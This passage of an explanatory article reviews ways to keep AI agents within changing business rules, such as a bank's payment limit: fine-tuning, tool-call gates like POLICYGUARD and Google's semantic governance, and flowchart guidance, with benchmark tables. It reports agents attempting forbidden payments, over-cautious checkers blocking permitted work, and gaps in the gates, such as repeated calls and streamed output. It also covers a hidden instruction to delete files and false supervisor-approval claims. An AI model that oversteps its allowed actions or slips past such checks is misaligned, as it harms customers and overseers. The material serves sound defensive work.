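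| Test | Untrained model, new rules in the prompt | Trained model, original rules | Trained model, new rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about pictures, rules in text | 13.2% | 65.9% | 48.7% |
| Same, rules with example images | 6.6% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Tool calls | 19.4% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Training also helped the model with the new rules, but in two of the three tests it did clearly worse with them than with the original ones.

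Liu and colleagues got a much worse result with Qwen3-32B. After the full training on 30,000 examples, the model succeeded in 25% of tasks when part of the document changed and in 5% when all of it did. The untrained model scored 53% with rules in its prompt. Fine-tuning on examples alone reduced the score to zero in both cases.

The two results probably differ because of the starting models. The small model that Wang and colleagues used could hardly follow any rules in a prompt, so training improved a skill it lacked. Qwen3-32B already had that skill, and training seems to have damaged it. More examples also lowered Qwen3-32B's score on questions about the original rules from 0.59 to 0.13 out of 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that it memorised solutions to the tasks instead of learning the rules. An agent like that might handle payments correctly but be unable to tell a customer the limit.

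These success rates don't show how many failures came from following the old rule. Neither study tested long conversations, and no published experiment seems to have trained a multi-turn agent on one limit, changed the limit, and counted how often the agent still applied the old one. The bank could run this test itself by putting the $2,000 limit in the prompt and sending the trained agent many requests for payments between $2,000 and $5,000.

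Repeating a trained rule in the prompt can make a model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues put the original rules back in the prompt of their trained model, its score on tool calls fell from 81.1% to 66.8%. They had trained the model to answer without the rules in the prompt, and the longer prompt may have caused the drop.

The bank could avoid much of the problem by keeping the limit out of the weights. It could state the limit in the prompt of every training task and vary it between tasks, so that a $3,000 payment is sometimes allowed and sometimes not. The agent then earns more reward by reading the limit than by memorising it. Elkoussy and Perez offer some support for this approach. They trained an agent on requests that each spelled out their own procedure, and it also improved on procedures it had not trained on.

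*SIRF* (2026), a system for detecting risky accounts and content, divides its rules in a similar way. It trains the stable rules into the model and handles the changeable ones with adjustable thresholds and light fine-tuning, because retraining for every change would cost too much.

### Checking each change before it happens

An outside check can stop a forbidden payment that the agent attempts despite its prompt and training. One example is POLICYGUARD, the model that approves or blocks each change to the records. It does not check calls that only read data. For each change, it reads the company's rules, the conversation and a checklist that a language model wrote in advance for the tool. If it blocks a call, it returns a message listing what is missing. At the bank, the message might be that $3,000 is above the limit and that the agent should call `escalate_to_human`.

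Kang and colleagues compared POLICYGUARD with ToolGuard, whose generated code checks a call without seeing the conversation. The table shows how many airline tasks each agent got right in all four attempts:

| Agent | Check | Should refuse (24 tasks) | Should make a change (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| | POLICYGUARD | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
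| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| | POLICYGUARD | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 |
| | POLICYGUARD | 24 | 6 |

With POLICYGUARD, every forbidden request was refused and the number of permitted changes did not fall. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused every forbidden request, but the number of permitted tasks it completed fell from 13 to 5. An organisation that tested only forbidden requests would have rated the two checks equally for that agent.

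The agent gets the full benefit only when a separate model reviews its calls. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls using the same rules and checklist, its pass^4 over all 50 tasks rose from 46% to 50%, whereas POLICYGUARD raised it to 58%.

A determined customer can sometimes get a forbidden request past even a separate reviewer. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 with POLICYGUARD got right every time fell from all 24 to 21.

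### Guiding the agent between calls

A check on record changes can't help if the agent goes wrong before it tries to change a record. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent often has to find a fault and talk the customer through fixing it, without changing any records itself.

POLICYGUIDE addresses this by turning the company's rules into a flowchart. Each time the customer writes, a second model works out which steps are complete and tells the agent what to do next. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the system removes the call and gives new advice. Kang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 and again counted the tasks the agent got right in all four attempts:

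| Setting | Correct response | No check | POLICYGUARD | POLICYGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Refuse | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| | Make a change | 5 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 9 of 26 |
| Retail | Refuse | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| | Make a change | 62 of 107 | 63 of 107 | 64 of 107 |
| Telecom | Refuse | 19 of 43 | 21 of 43 | 31 of 43 |
| | Make a change | 3 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 39 of 71 |

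The average pass^4 across the three settings rose from 42% to 62%, mostly because of gains on the telecom tasks. In a separate check of 160 telecom runs, POLICYGUIDE also raised the share of runs in which the agent both solved the problem and followed every required step in order, from 17.5% to 56.2%.

With the same flowchart in its own prompt but no second model to track its progress, the agent completed no more permitted changes than before in any setting, and its overall pass^4 on a set of 40 retail tasks fell from 58% to 35%.

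After POLICYGUIDE removes one early call, however, it lets further calls through until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeated the $3,000 payment would succeed. To enforce a payment limit, the bank would need a gate that blocks every attempt.

### Reviewers that make the agent talk too much

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) uses a reviewing model to comment on each proposed tool call before it runs, and the agent can revise the call up to five times. With GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer, average success on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while airline and retail results fell slightly.

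Rule violations fell from 31% to 18% of the agent's failures, and needless talk rose from 10% to 27%. If these shares apply to the runs above, failures from violations fell from about 16% to 8% of all runs, while those from needless talk rose from about 5% to 12%. The reviewer often complained that a correct call lacked an explanation for the user. It made the same mistake on a simpler benchmark, where it expected to see results from calls that had not yet run. Telling it that a tool call needs no accompanying text cut the share of cases with pointless reviews on that benchmark from 23% to 8%.

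Google now offers a similar check as a product. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, customers write rules in ordinary language and attach them to an agent or a tool. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that a judging model compares each proposed call with those rules and with the user's request. A call that fails either comparison never runs.

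In Google's example, an agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete draft files. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it. The same test could stop the bank's agent from paying a company that appears only in an old payment memo.

The feature is still in preview, and Pogorelec gives no accuracy figures. Google warns that verdicts may vary. The judge receives only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the written rules, so the bank's list of frozen companies would have to be in one of them. The judge doesn't check responses that the model streams (sends piece by piece).

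### When the rule is ambiguous

The bank's new limit doesn't specify whether the agent should escalate a payment confirmed before the limit changed or let it go ahead. For example, a customer might have confirmed a $3,000 payment on Monday, to be sent on Friday, and the limit changed on Wednesday.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose written rules differed from what the organisation wanted. Existing memory systems, which store lessons from earlier tasks, almost never helped because they treated the written rules as correct. PolicyBank instead keeps notes on how the rules apply to each tool and revises those notes after corrections during testing. It closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle. The corrections are essential because an agent can't work out what the organisation intended from the written rules alone.

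A wrong interpretation of a rule is harder to find and correct when it is in the model's weights, because it isn't written down. A program that checks the rule makes the interpretation explicit, but someone has to choose that interpretation, and if they choose wrongly, the program will apply the mistake to every customer.

Models that check compliance may lean towards caution. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a checker that tended to interpret rules strictly and raised some false alarms. Its developers generally prefer false alarms to missed violations, since staff can review the flagged applications. But in a gate that blocks actions automatically, the same kind of false alarm would stop a customer's payment.

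Google recommends a dry run, in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything. The bank could use one to find ambiguous rules. If the judge gives different verdicts on similar payments, the compliance team probably needs to rewrite the rule.

### Why keep the gate after training?

Training and gates work well together. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* kept the gate in place after training the agent on its verdicts, and the share of rollouts in which the gate intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%. These figures come from one training run, but a smaller model showed a similar fall, from 36.1% to 10.6%. Fewer interventions mean fewer failed calls and retries, but in the remaining 8.8% of rollouts, forbidden calls would have run without the gate. Some of the improvement also came from the agent avoiding permitted actions, which a gate can't correct because it can only block calls.

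The gate prevented all successful attacks on the untrained agent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 35.5% to 32.2% overall and from 33.3% to 19.0% in travel. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, however, a gate raised the untrained agent's success rate from 21.7% to 30.0%. The gain is only five runs in 60, but it is plausible because making a forbidden change there usually fails the task anyway.

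An agent with a low intervention rate may still be unsafe. Suppose the bank's untrained agent commits 100 violations a month, of which the gate catches 90. Training on the gate's verdicts might eliminate 80 of those 90, but it wouldn't discourage the 10 that the gate misses. Interventions would fall from 90 to 10 a month, while 10 violations would still reach customers' accounts. The share of violations that the gate catches would fall from 90% to 50%. The bank therefore also needs to check a sample of approved calls, preferably with a different checker or with staff.

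The delay depends on the type of check. A compiled program adds almost none, while a judging model can add a lot:

- The reviewer in *Reinforced Agent* increased the average length of a τ²-bench run from 159 to 384 seconds.
- POLICYGUARD blocked 37–58% of attempted record changes and added 1.7 to 3.8 turns to tasks that required a permitted change, which previously took about 18 to 23 turns.
- POLICYGUIDE cost about $0.40 per conversation.

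Replacing POLICYGUARD's GPT-5.4 judge with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini cut the total cost of a run by only about 13%, and pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

For a fixed payment limit, the bank can avoid most of these costs by using a simple program. When the limit changes, it should update the program first, since that stops payments above $2,000 even if the agent still applies the old limit. The program should also return an error that the agent can act on:

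```json
{
  "error": "escalation_required",
  "limit_usd": 2000,
  "next_step": "escalate_to_human"
}
```

The bank can then update the prompt and count how many payments between $2,000 and $5,000 the program blocks. If the number stays high, the agent is probably still following the old limit, and the bank has a reason to retrain it.
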